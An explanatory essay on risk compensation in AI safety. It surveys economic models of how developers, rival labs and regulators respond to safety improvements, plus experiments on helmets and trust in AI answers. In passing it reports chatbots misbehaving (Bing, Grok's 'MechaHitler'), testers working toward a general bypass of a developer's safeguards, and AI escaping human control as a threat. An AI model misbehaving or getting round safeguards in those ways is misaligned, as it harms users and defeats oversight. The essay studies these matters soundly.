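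Aviation has probably followed such a curve. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. The first improvements in safety therefore led to more deaths by making flying popular. Later improvements had much less of this effect, because airlines had little left to gain from recklessness. Even flying as carelessly as possible would save a passenger only a few minutes and a little money. In the table the response eventually stops completely, but Trammell doesn't think it ever would, since making planes 1% safer would still lead to slightly more flying or slightly less care.

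The developer's expected value rises with every row of the table with a ceiling, from 1 to 1.21, 1.89 and 2.75 as S goes from 1 to 8. A rise in risk can therefore be worth accepting for anyone who shares the developer's values, but other people may not share them. Suppose the public benefits from capability as much as the developer does but puts a value of 3 on life without the system. The public's expected value starts at 3, falls to 2.43 at S = 2, and doesn't get back to 3 until S is about 4.3.

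Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, had already described this gap in words and called it a "dangerous valley". Even a selfish developer is too afraid of a very unsafe system to deploy it, and a very safe system does little harm. A system in between is safe enough for the developer to want to deploy it, but too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator could block deployments that carry more risk than society accepts. They also expect research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, to do far more good than harm if funders take precautions.

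The developer may also misjudge the danger. If it believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k. At S = 2 and k = 1, this error cuts survival from 0.61 to 0.22. More safety work still lowers survival, but from a lower starting level. Compensation becomes stronger when the developer overestimates what each additional piece of safety work achieves. Guest and colleagues worry about a similar error among the public. They suggest that Microsoft may have helped the world by releasing its Bing chatbot without the training that would have made it behave better. The chatbot's conduct alarmed people without doing much harm, and the training might not have worked on more powerful systems.

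### Restraint and delay

Trammell concludes from the model that two conditions must hold for compensation to be more than complete. The developer must prefer life without the system to a catastrophe, and fear of the catastrophe must be keeping the developer far below the level it would otherwise choose. Heroin meets the second condition, since it kills fewer people than alcohol largely because its danger puts most people off. Trammell thinks that if chemists made heroin as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people.

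Compensation also depends on how quickly the developer can respond. A developer that has already settled its plans when the safety work arrives cannot compensate for it, at least for a while. Safety improves during this delay, but the delay also makes compensation hard to detect. Researchers who see no faster deployment a month after publishing a safety technique have learned very little about its long-run effect.

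The model leaves out calendar time, so it can't show the added risk from deploying earlier. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates danger that builds up with each month a system is in use from danger that comes with each gain in capability. Suppose a safeguard cuts the first kind from 2% a month to 1% and leads the developer to deploy a year earlier. Over the next two years, the system is in use for 24 months at 1% instead of 12 months at 2%, so the safeguard achieves nothing. Over five years, it is in use for 60 months at 1% instead of 48 at 2%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 62% to 45%. The benefit grows because the early start adds only 12 months of use, while the safeguard reduces the risk every month. The extra months don't themselves add danger of the second kind, but the developer reaches each new level of capability with one year less of safety research.

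Trammell's readers mainly objected that AI developers show little restraint. If developers are already going nearly as fast as they can, safety work can do little to speed them up, so it keeps nearly all of its direct effect. Trammell largely agreed about the present, and added to the introduction that it was unclear whether compensation mattered much for AI. But he expected restraint to grow, because a developer whose system might bring utopia or disaster has a strong reason to hold back, and therefore a strong reason to go ahead once the danger seems smaller.

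The same disagreement came up a year later. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) argued that company leaders and governments will hold back AI only because of problems they can understand, so solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the ones they overlook. One commenter doubted that leaders hold back even for obvious problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

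Events in 2026 gave Trammell's prediction some support. In April, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend or run critical software, because the model was so good at hacking. The company said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). So at least one developer held back a valuable product for safety reasons and responded quickly when safeguards improved.

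This doesn't mean that the safeguards backfired, because they pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore released much more of the useful capability than of the dangerous kind, a difference that Trammell's single quantity C can't represent. But testers at the UK's AI Security Institute made progress in a brief trial towards a general way around the safeguards, so Anthropic may have released some of the dangerous capability too.

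### Safety work that loses least

If compensation is a serious concern, Trammell advises doing safety work where developers will take a long time to respond to it, and on systems they are going to deploy anyway. Making a moderately capable system safer does little to encourage a bigger one, whereas making the most powerful systems safer may persuade a developer to release them. But he notes that developers will do a lot of their own safety work on systems close to release, so work by outsiders may only replace it.

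Trammell also uses the formula to suggest that safety work loses less of its effect when developers underestimate how much good it does, or when they place a lower value on life without AI. He speculates that the second condition might favour work on Chinese systems over American ones, since Americans are richer and have more to lose, but he allows that the reverse could be true of the people who make the decisions.

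A limit on capability preserves the whole direct effect of safety work. If a regulator holds C at 1 while safety work rises from 2 to 4, survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. Tests that reveal dangers the developer had missed also avoid the problem of compensation, because they give the developer a reason to choose a lower C. The reader who raised the restraint objection thought that a lot of technical safety research works like such tests, by helping developers agree on how great the risks are and so making it less likely that one unusually optimistic company will press ahead. Trammell welcomed this point and said that concern about compensation could then be an argument for keeping safety research that way.

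Dai would go further and make it a top priority to explain the problems that leaders don't yet understand. But once leaders understand a problem, they start to hold back deployment because of it, and solving it may then do harm if other problems remain hidden. Another commenter replied that problems usually become clear gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to help people understand it.

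### When a later failure is a worse one

In Trammell's model, safety work can raise risk only because the developer decides to do more. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that it could raise risk even without such a decision. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones, and it would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

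They apply this to AI with four premises:

1. AI is certain to fail at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

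On Cappelen and colleagues' argument, we shouldn't make AI safer. The restraint objection doesn't avoid this conclusion, because AI grows more powerful during the delay even if developers were already going at full speed. They don't extend the argument to every technology, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

They consider three replies. Optimists deny the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. This requires a high chance of success. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a safeguard. The safeguard either prevents failure altogether or delays it until AI is powerful enough to kill 100,000. It reduces expected deaths only if its chance of preventing failure is above 90%. If the delay only doubled the death toll, a chance above 50% would be enough.

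Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires precision, while destruction doesn't. Powerful AI may help defence stay roughly equal to attack, but even a brief advantage for attack could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't establish that a failure is certain or that damage will keep growing faster than protection.

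The second reply appeals to mitigation, or limiting the damage when a failure happens, like a net under the climber. They answer that large disasters are much harder to undo than to cause, and that mitigation may itself delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures both make failures less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so they might be a great idea even though she would climb higher.

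The third reply is to count everything that happens, as consequential accounting does, instead of stopping at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give a good example against their own argument. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but of course we should still save it. They respond that in AI the later disasters are not certain, and that an early one might lead people to prevent them. They add that if the reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for each climb in a series.

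This last point holds for a climber who starts again from the ground. AI developers don't have to start again after an accident, because they still have their models, chips and knowledge. If an early disaster doesn't stop or slow them, refusing the safeguard adds 10,000 deaths and doesn't change the later disaster. So the argument needs separate evidence that small disasters have a large and lasting effect on AI development.

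Readers of Cappelen and colleagues raised other objections. One complained that the argument assumes its conclusion, and another that developers are rushing ahead without any promising safety methods. A third noted that many people who fear an AI catastrophe want to pause development. A pause is a safety measure that keeps the climber near the ground, so the argument's third premise does not hold for a pause. The argument is much stronger against safeguards that mainly keep an increasingly powerful system running without visible trouble.

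### Developers with a safety budget

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, instead describes developers as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which the post calls increasing the developer's safety budget.

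Whether a developer compensates for better safety techniques depends on what it holds fixed. Suppose it uses a technique that halves its risk but slows its work by 20%. Researchers then find two independent techniques that each halve the risk with a 10% slowdown. If the developer holds the slowdown at 20%, it adopts both and cuts its risk to a quarter of the original level. If it holds its risk at half, it adopts only one and works faster, but is no safer than before.

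Redwood Research describes two situations in which the budget model works. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because it fears what a rival would do with the lead. If the developer uses a better safety technique to go faster, the advocate should approve, because both want the same balance between risks. Making such a developer more capable can lead it to put more resources into safety, because each further gain in speed is worth less to it.

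In the other situation, the developer cares less about the danger, but valuable employees can threaten to quit unless it makes concessions. It agrees to give up a certain amount, and the employees choose the safety measures. They pick those that reduce risk most for that amount, so better techniques directly increase safety. This assumes that the developer doesn't renegotiate when the same level of safety requires it to give up less.

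The model fails when pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then tries to satisfy those people, and may reject an excellent technique because they don't value it. External assessors will focus on whatever they can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, and inspectors must be able to verify them. In principle, a law could limit the yearly risk of an AI takeover and let companies find the cheapest way to comply. Redwood Research considers this implausible because it expects companies to impose a risk of around 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find insane if they believed the estimate.

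It therefore advises safety advocates to consider which measures they can get companies to adopt, and which will work even if the company isn't sincere. Trammell's analysis of mistaken beliefs gives another reason to choose measures carefully. If regulators or the public overrate a visible safeguard, they may let a developer deploy a more dangerous system than the safeguard can handle.

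## Models of rival developers, suppliers and regulators

In Trammell's model, only the developer's own fear of a catastrophe holds it back. Real developers also worry about rivals finishing first, build on each other's products, and follow rules that apply only within certain borders. Economists and political scientists have built small models of each of these situations. In some of them, a safety measure raises total risk, and the models are mainly useful for identifying the conditions this requires.

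### Safer technology in a race

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets readers experiment with a model of companies competing to build a powerful and risky technology. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built the app with Robert Trager, introduces it by asking why a safety discovery might fail to reduce risk. In the group's example, researchers find a cheap way to make most AI systems behave as intended and tell every company about it, but some years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

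In the model, a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which gives it a better chance of beating its rivals. A safety breakthrough improves the terms of this trade. Suppose it halves the risk at every level of performance (the numbers are invented):

| Performance | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 2% |
| Medium | 10% | 5% |
| Highest achievable | 20% | 10% |

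Before the breakthrough, a company that will accept a 10% risk sold the medium system. Now it can sell the best system at the same risk, so its performance improves and its risk stays at 10%. A reckless company that already sold the best system has no better one to switch to, so its risk falls from 20% to 10%. If a second breakthrough halves the risk again, both companies sell the best system at a 5% risk.

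Modeling Cooperation calls the top of this range the performance boundary, beyond which more performance isn't worth the cost. As with the ceiling in Trammell's model, total safety rises reliably only once companies are at the boundary. Like the readers who objected to Trammell's argument, Modeling Cooperation therefore expects safety research to help most when companies care least about safety. With moderately careful companies, only large improvements are sure to help. The boundary can also move if a safety technique gives researchers ideas for more capable systems. Some compensation then returns, though probably less than among companies far below the boundary.

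A safety breakthrough backfires when it raises total risk, not merely when its whole benefit is lost. For total risk to rise, the safety improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular formula must determine who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In Trammell's formula, too, safety work protects equally well at every level of capability, which helps explain why backfire occurs so easily there. Many real techniques are less general. For example, a filter that catches one model's dangerous answers may do little for a much more capable model.

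### When the developer behind takes the risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote an early model of rival developers, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe it as a game in which developers make a single decision and may sacrifice safety to finish first. Later models follow the race over time or treat the developers as unequal, so they can show when a developer that has fallen behind takes more risk.

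*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each round, a state can wait or deploy what it has. If it deploys, it can choose a more capable version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Much depends on enmity, which is how bad each state thinks it would be for the other to win.

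A state that is far behind gives up, because it would probably lose even if it cut corners on safety. A state that can accept its rival's victory waits. The danger comes from a state that is close enough to win by cutting corners and hostile enough to want to. Its recklessness may also push the leader into taking more risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, where a runner slightly behind may be tempted to take a short cut, while runners who are level have little reason to risk being caught cheating.

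On this account, the effect of a safety measure that slows the leader depends on what the follower was already doing. A hostile follower that had given up may be tempted to start cutting corners. If the follower was already cutting corners and now catches up, the shared risk falls. As in Trammell's model, making the technology safer can raise total risk up to a point, beyond which it lowers the risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because it takes less to get them to deploy the riskiest versions, after which they can't offset further safety improvements by taking more risk.

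People seem to behave somewhat like the follower in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind in a laboratory race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when the price of computing power changes. Each developer buys computing power (compute) and divides it between performance and safety:

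Performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

Safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how quickly extra compute pays off, and θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the multiplier is 0.71 if θ is 2 and 1.19 if θ is 0.5. Among identical developers, more expensive compute therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on AI chips could raise or lower safety depending on θ. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

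The effect of subsidizing one developer is harder to predict. A huge subsidy makes everyone safer, because the rivals can no longer compete and the winner is free to be careful, but a modest one may only give the others a reason to take less care. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, adds that a small lead can be more dangerous than an even race.

Whether to subsidise the more careful of two developers depends on why it is more careful. If it fears a disaster more than its rival does, giving it cheap compute can lead the rival to cut corners by more than the careful developer can make up for. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, it was safer to subsidise the less careful developer, which then felt less pressure, while the careful one still refused to give up much safety to keep up. If the careful developer instead thinks safety is harder to achieve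 than its rival thinks it is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the careful developer, provided the two disagree strongly enough.

Jensen and colleagues arrived at these claims by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values and keeping the patterns that held in all of them. They did not prove the claims. In the summary, they conclude that changing prices alone is not a very promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

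### A rule that lets the supplier do less

Often one company trains a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator can set safety requirements for either company or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that setting requirements only for the second company can make the final product less safe.

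In this model, the regulator announces minimum safety levels. The general developer then builds the AI model to some level of safety, the specialist can raise it further, and the two share the revenue. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, which they split equally, and adding *x* units of safety costs *x*². Each company earns 1 per unit of safety, so it adds safety until the marginal cost, 2*x*, also reaches 1, which happens at *x* = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

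Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.9. The product is already safer than that, but the requirement lets the general developer invest nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.9 alone. The general developer earns 0.90, up from 0.75. The specialist earns 0.90 and spends 0.81, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

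Without the rule, investing nothing would have been a bad plan for the general developer, because the specialist would have added only 0.5 and the general developer would have earned 0.5. The rule guarantees that the specialist will do the missing work.

| Minimum safety required | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
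| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Specialist 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| General developer 0.5, specialist 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General developer 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a safety minimum between 0.75 and 1.0 backfires if it applies only to the specialist. Below 0.75, the general developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 1.0, safety has to rise, but the general developer still pushes most of the work onto the specialist and leaves it with no profit.

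Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs have this shape and both companies receive some of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire. The range of minimums that backfire grows with the general developer's share. If that developer received a fifth of the revenue in the example above, only minimums between 0.9 and 1.0 would backfire.

The fixed equal split is a simplification, because in the paper the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule and before either invests. One of its examples has revenue of 1 per unit of safety and a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist. The split that gives the companies the highest joint profit then moves from half each to about 88% for the general developer, which does half of the safety work. Bargaining avoids much of the waste in this example, but the rule still backfires, though final safety falls only from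 0.50 to 0.49.

Setting a minimum for both companies prevents the backfire. A minimum of 0.5 is enough for the general developer, even though it was already doing that much. Higher minimums for both can raise both safety and profits, as the last row of the table shows. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds, but half of the resulting revenue goes to the other company, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. A legal minimum for both makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

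The backfire can happen only if buyers pay for safety, because otherwise the general developer has no voluntary investment in safety to withdraw. There is reason to expect buyers to pay something. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the companies that build on a model bear some of the costs of its safety failures, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally increases investment in safety. Buyers must also be able to tell whether a product is safe. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models users and AI companies, finds that the cost of monitoring is a key influence on whether companies develop AI safely. Without affordable monitoring, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

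### Rules that cover one company

In two papers from November 2026, the economist Li Gan extends the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to rival companies and rival countries. Both papers cover a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations.

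Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three equal laboratories that each devote 50% of their compute to making AI more capable, hoping to win a commercial prize. If one laboratory almost stops this work, its rivals cut their share to 35%, and total risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is a spillover benefit, but a rule that bound all three would have cut the risk to 6%.

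The rivals don't always respond this way. When one laboratory slows down, the others become more likely to win. Each month of lead now shifts a rival's odds by more, which is a reason to speed up. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, so any further gain is worth less to it by comparison. For small changes among *N* equal laboratories, the rivals slow down if

prize / value each laboratory keeps without winning > N × (N − 2)

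and speed up if the ratio is lower. The threshold is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 8 for four. In a field of two, restraint by one therefore always encourages restraint by the other. In a field of four, restraint by one slows the rest only if the prize is more than eight times what a losing laboratory keeps.

Gan also calculates how much of a safety improvement the racing laboratories lose by going faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and no laboratory changes speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. If the laboratories respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, the risk falls only to 66%. Rebound therefore cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and it never cancelled more than about a third across the larger improvements Gan tried.

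The same calculation is relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The signatories promised safety controls and outside audits, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. If the accord led every laboratory in the model to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the laboratories would also race harder, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%.

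### Rules that stop at a border

A national rule does not bind foreign developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does some research of its own, but at first about 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. It works at full speed whatever the leader does, and either country can cause a global catastrophe. The table shows the total risk when only the leader adopts each measure. In the middle column, the danger ends for everyone as soon as one country finishes, perhaps because that country can then protect the world. In the last column, each country remains dangerous until it finishes.

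| Leader's measure | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| None, both race | 80% | 99% |
| Pause of 12 months, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| More safety research without slowing down | 57% | 99% |
| Research may use only older AI models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

The monthly limit cuts the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% if one ignores the follower, but total risk rises from 80% to 97% in the middle column. To stay under the limit, the leader slows down late in the period, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems before anyone has finished. The follower's contribution to total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. In this model, whether a delay helps depends on when it happens. The pause, by contrast, comes at the beginning, while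 both countries' systems are still relatively weak.

The follower's own research speed also matters. Once a leader stops, the follower soon has little left to copy, so in Gan's example it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A leader that keeps moving stays ahead only if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. At the same level of capability, the follower's research is about 13% as fast as the leader's at full speed. Speed grows with the square root of the compute used, so the leader can stay ahead by using just under 0.9% of its compute for capability research. But keeping a very narrow lead does not prevent displacement, since the monthly limit raises total risk even though the leader stays in first place.

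Keeping ideas from spreading makes pausing safer. If half as much progress leaked to the follower, the leader could pause for about 15 months without being overtaken, and total risk would be 18%, compared with 29% for the 12-month pause. An agreement also helps, mainly by allowing longer pauses. A joint pause of 12 months leaves total risk at 27%, only slightly lower than when the leader pauses alone, while a joint pause of 24 months reduces it to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

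Whether a rule raises or lowers total risk can depend on this assumption, and nobody knows what the first very powerful AI would do about the others. Restricting researchers to older AI models raises total risk from 80% to 87% in the middle column but lowers it from 99% to 97% in the last. The large benefit of extra safety research also disappears in the last column, to the nearest percentage point.

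Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and assume that danger depends only on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research. A follower that races to catch up with a paused leader therefore adds no danger until it overtakes. Both firms can choose restraint without any rule, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. They prefer keeping pace with safety research to racing only if the danger from racing outweighs the profit growth they would give up. If racing would increase their profits by 10% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as racing firms do, racing has to carry a disaster rate equivalent to at least 5% a year. Faster safety research has the opposite effect to risk compensation, making restraint more attractive because the firms give up less growth.

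How much it matters that a follower catches up depends partly on whether a system behind the frontier is dangerous in its own right. For many kinds of misuse it clearly is, as the companion apps with no guardrails show. If the main concern is escape from human control, and only the most capable AI in the world could manage it, catching up matters less, at least until the follower takes the lead.

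### Conditions and sizes

A model can prove that something is possible. The example with the 0.9 minimum shows that a safety requirement can make a product less safe. Models also show which facts determine whether the result is good or bad, such as whether buyers pay for safety, how fast a follower can move without copying, and how much performance can still improve. A regulator could investigate all of these before adopting a rule.

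The models are much weaker evidence about how large rebound is. It is about a quarter to a third in Gan's model of three laboratories and well over 100% in some of Trammell's examples, and neither figure comes from observing developers. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says that the results don't prove any universal ranking of policies. Better data may be slow to arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, but finds limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Measurements of how people responded when they lost access to an AI system are a better guide to the size of rebound than any of these models, even if they cover smaller risks than the models do.

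## Experiments on whether people take more risk when a system seems safer

Researchers can measure risk compensation directly by randomly assigning people to have protection or go without it, then comparing how much risk the two groups take. Psychologists have tried this with bicycle helmets. Experiments with AI are newer, and most measure how much people trust a system, which is only part of what researchers need to estimate rebound.

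### A helmet and a balloon

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. About half wore the eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and the rest on a baseball cap. The tracker didn't record anything. Participants then pumped up balloons on a computer screen. Each pump added imaginary money, but the balloon could burst on any pump from the first to the 128th, and they then lost the money for that balloon. They could stop and bank their money at any time.

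Over 30 balloons, the helmet group averaged 40.4 pumps on the balloons that didn't burst, and the cap group averaged 31.1. The difference is 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect. The helmet group also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about appetite for thrills and new experiences. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, so the helmet doesn't seem to have increased risk-taking by calming people down.

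This experiment can't provide a figure for rebound, because a helmet doesn't stop a balloon on a screen from bursting and so had no direct benefit for rebound to cancel. Taking more risk was also sensible. A player who always stops after *n* pumps has a (128 − *n*)/128 chance of keeping the money, which makes 64 the best place to stop. Both groups were too cautious, but the helmet group was less so, and stopping at 40.4 pumps instead of 31.1 raises average winnings by about 18%.

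Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind, an effect psychologists call priming. In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen (2018) suggest instead that the experimenters may have conveyed what they expected to happen, since they knew what they were testing and spent some time adjusting each person's headgear. Some participants may also have been students who knew about the laboratory's well-publicised helmet research. Experimenters' beliefs did influence participants in the four experiments of *The role of experimenter belief in social priming* (2018), where behaviour depended on which cue the experimenter believed the participant had seen, and the cue itself had no effect. Earlier studies of another kind of prime had found that reminders of God make people take more risks, supposedly because they expect protection, but *Do Religious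 Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two of those studies with 1,104 people and found no such effect.

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to reproduce the helmet result with 40 people and a different gamble. On each turn, players chose between a risky gamble, with an even chance of 11 cents or nothing, and a safer one with the same average payoff, such as an even chance of 5 or 6 cents. The helmet group did not take more risks in general and was no more thrill-seeking than the control group. But against the safest alternative, the helmet group chose the risky gamble 49% of the time and the control group 26%.

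This result only weakly supports the original finding, since it comes from one of five pairings in two groups of 20. The helmet group wore a shower cap and a helmet over the electrodes that recorded their brain activity, while the control group wore only the electrodes. Discomfort might have made the helmet group pay less attention to the options, which would fit with their choosing the risky gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was.

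### Helmets on the road

Helmets do reduce a danger that cyclists face. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmet wearers take more risks. Eighteen did not support the idea, three were mixed and two supported it. Both supporting studies came from the same laboratory. One was the balloon experiment, and the other measured how closely drivers passed Walker on his bicycle, which has more to do with the drivers' behaviour than the cyclist's. In ten of the 23 studies, helmeted cyclists behaved more safely than others, for example by being less likely to have been drinking.

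The count makes the case against risk compensation look stronger than it is. Sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash records, which compare people who choose to wear helmets with people who don't. Careful people may be more likely to choose a helmet, and they could ride a little faster because of it and still be more careful than people who don't wear one.

Only three studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. One of them, *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2011), had 35 volunteers. Those used to helmets rode more slowly without one, while the others rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count this as not supporting risk compensation, because slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that people speed up when they start wearing one. That reasoning is fair for new wearers, but for regular wearers, comparing how they ride with and without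 a helmet is the right way to estimate the net effect, unless they slowed down only because something familiar was missing.

The best data for calculating rebound come from *Risk Compensation*, a controlled trial of a campaign to promote helmets, which filmed 587 cyclists. Men averaged 19.2 km/h with helmets and 16.8 km/h without, while women's speeds were about the same either way. If the risk of serious injury rises with the square of speed, as the energy of a crash does, the men's extra speed raised their risk by 31%. A helmet that halves the risk at any given speed would still leave them 35% safer, and rebound would cancel 31% of the helmet's benefit. The helmet would backfire only if it prevented less than 23% of serious injuries at a given speed.

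The square rule and the halving are assumptions. The men also chose whether to wear the helmets, so fast riders may have been more willing to wear them, which would make the true rebound smaller. The trial's own conclusion was that the men's compensation was moderate and unlikely to cancel the helmet's protection.

### Trust in AI answers

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments on how people respond to mistaken AI answers by whether they measured scepticism (doubting the answer), verification (checking it) or reliance (acting on it). Someone may doubt an answer and still act on it because checking takes too long.

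In the largest of these experiments, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) measured how much a representative sample of 4,927 American adults trusted search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted identical text less if they believed that AI had written it. Adding links to sources made them trust the AI's answers more and more willing to share them with a friend. Broken or invented links increased trust just as much as valid ones.

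A link to a source is a safeguard because a reader can follow it and discover that the AI is wrong. An invented link is just as reassuring but doesn't offer this protection. People who trusted the AI more also spent less time evaluating its answers. This correlation is what one would expect if the links made people less careful, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Other features lowered trust. When Li and Aral used colour to highlight the parts of an answer about which the AI was more or less confident, people trusted the answer less, whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Designers expect signs of high confidence to increase trust. Invented ratings from other users raised trust when they showed that 65% to 95% had found an answer helpful, and lowered it when they showed 5% to 35%.

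Warnings can also make people more careful. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appear during a chatbot conversation. In the week with warnings, participants thought the chatbot's answers were less likely to be correct than they had the month before, and reported being more cautious. Their overall trust in chatbots did not change. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other events could explain some of the difference.

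Thirteen participants described the warnings as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. The last two descriptions suggest how the warnings could cause risk compensation. A user who expects a warning whenever something is wrong may stop checking answers that come without one. Ordinary disclaimers may have very little effect either way. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found in a survey of 52 people that moving a disclaimer or making it bolder had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them.

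People who rely more on an AI may also check its advice less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave people an AI's advice, its explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and made less use of the evidence (−0.29). The second correlation explains only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence. The cause could also run the other way, since people who studied the evidence may have found mistakes and lost confidence in the AI.

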